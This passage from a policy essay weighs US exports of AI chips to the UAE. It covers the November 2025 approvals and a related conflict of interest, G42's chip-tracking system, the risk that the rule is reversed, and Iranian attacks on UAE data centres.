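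The approvals of November 2025 also involved a conflict of interest. Before they were granted, the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The purchase makes it harder to trust that the administration decided on security grounds alone, though it doesn't prove that the decision was influenced.

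The risk that the UAE would otherwise turn to China is a weaker argument for supplying it than it was in 2023, though supporters often cite it. Huawei's chips are less powerful than American ones, break down more often and use more energy, and the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, has said of American technology, "We are not hedging." If he means it, the United States could ask for much more in return without losing the UAE as a customer.

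There are better arguments for supplying the UAE with chips. It has cheap energy and plenty of money, and it has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy over ten years. It hosts American forces, and the Commerce Department cited its help during the US and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2026 as a reason for loosening the controls. G42 is also testing a system that uses cryptography to track the work done on its chips and lets American officials check who is using them. If it works, it could reveal misuse that an inspector visiting the building would miss, though the system is voluntary and G42 runs it.

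Supplying the UAE with chips under enforceable conditions looks better justified than refusing to supply them or supplying them freely. The November rule brought American policy closer to this approach, though it limits what data centres may do for Chinese companies and does not require G42's tracking system.

### If the supply stopped

The UAE can now buy chips more freely than at any time since 2023, but only under an American regulation that a later administration could reverse. The Bureau of Industry and Security has warned that it may downgrade countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule. If the UAE lost its status, it would keep its data, its copies of Falcon and the chips it had already received. It could keep running its models and training modest new ones for several years, but it would fall further behind countries that could still buy the latest chips.

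Data centres in the UAE face a different risk, military attack. Iran attacked data centres in the UAE and Bahrain early in the war that began in February 2026, and in July Just Security reported that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. It estimated that a six-month construction delay, together with higher building and insurance costs, would make data centres in the UAE less profitable than those in the United States. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX is also investing in a data centre near Paris whose main customer is the French AI company Mistral. This would give the UAE a stake in AI beyond the range of Iranian missiles, but under laws the UAE doesn't control.
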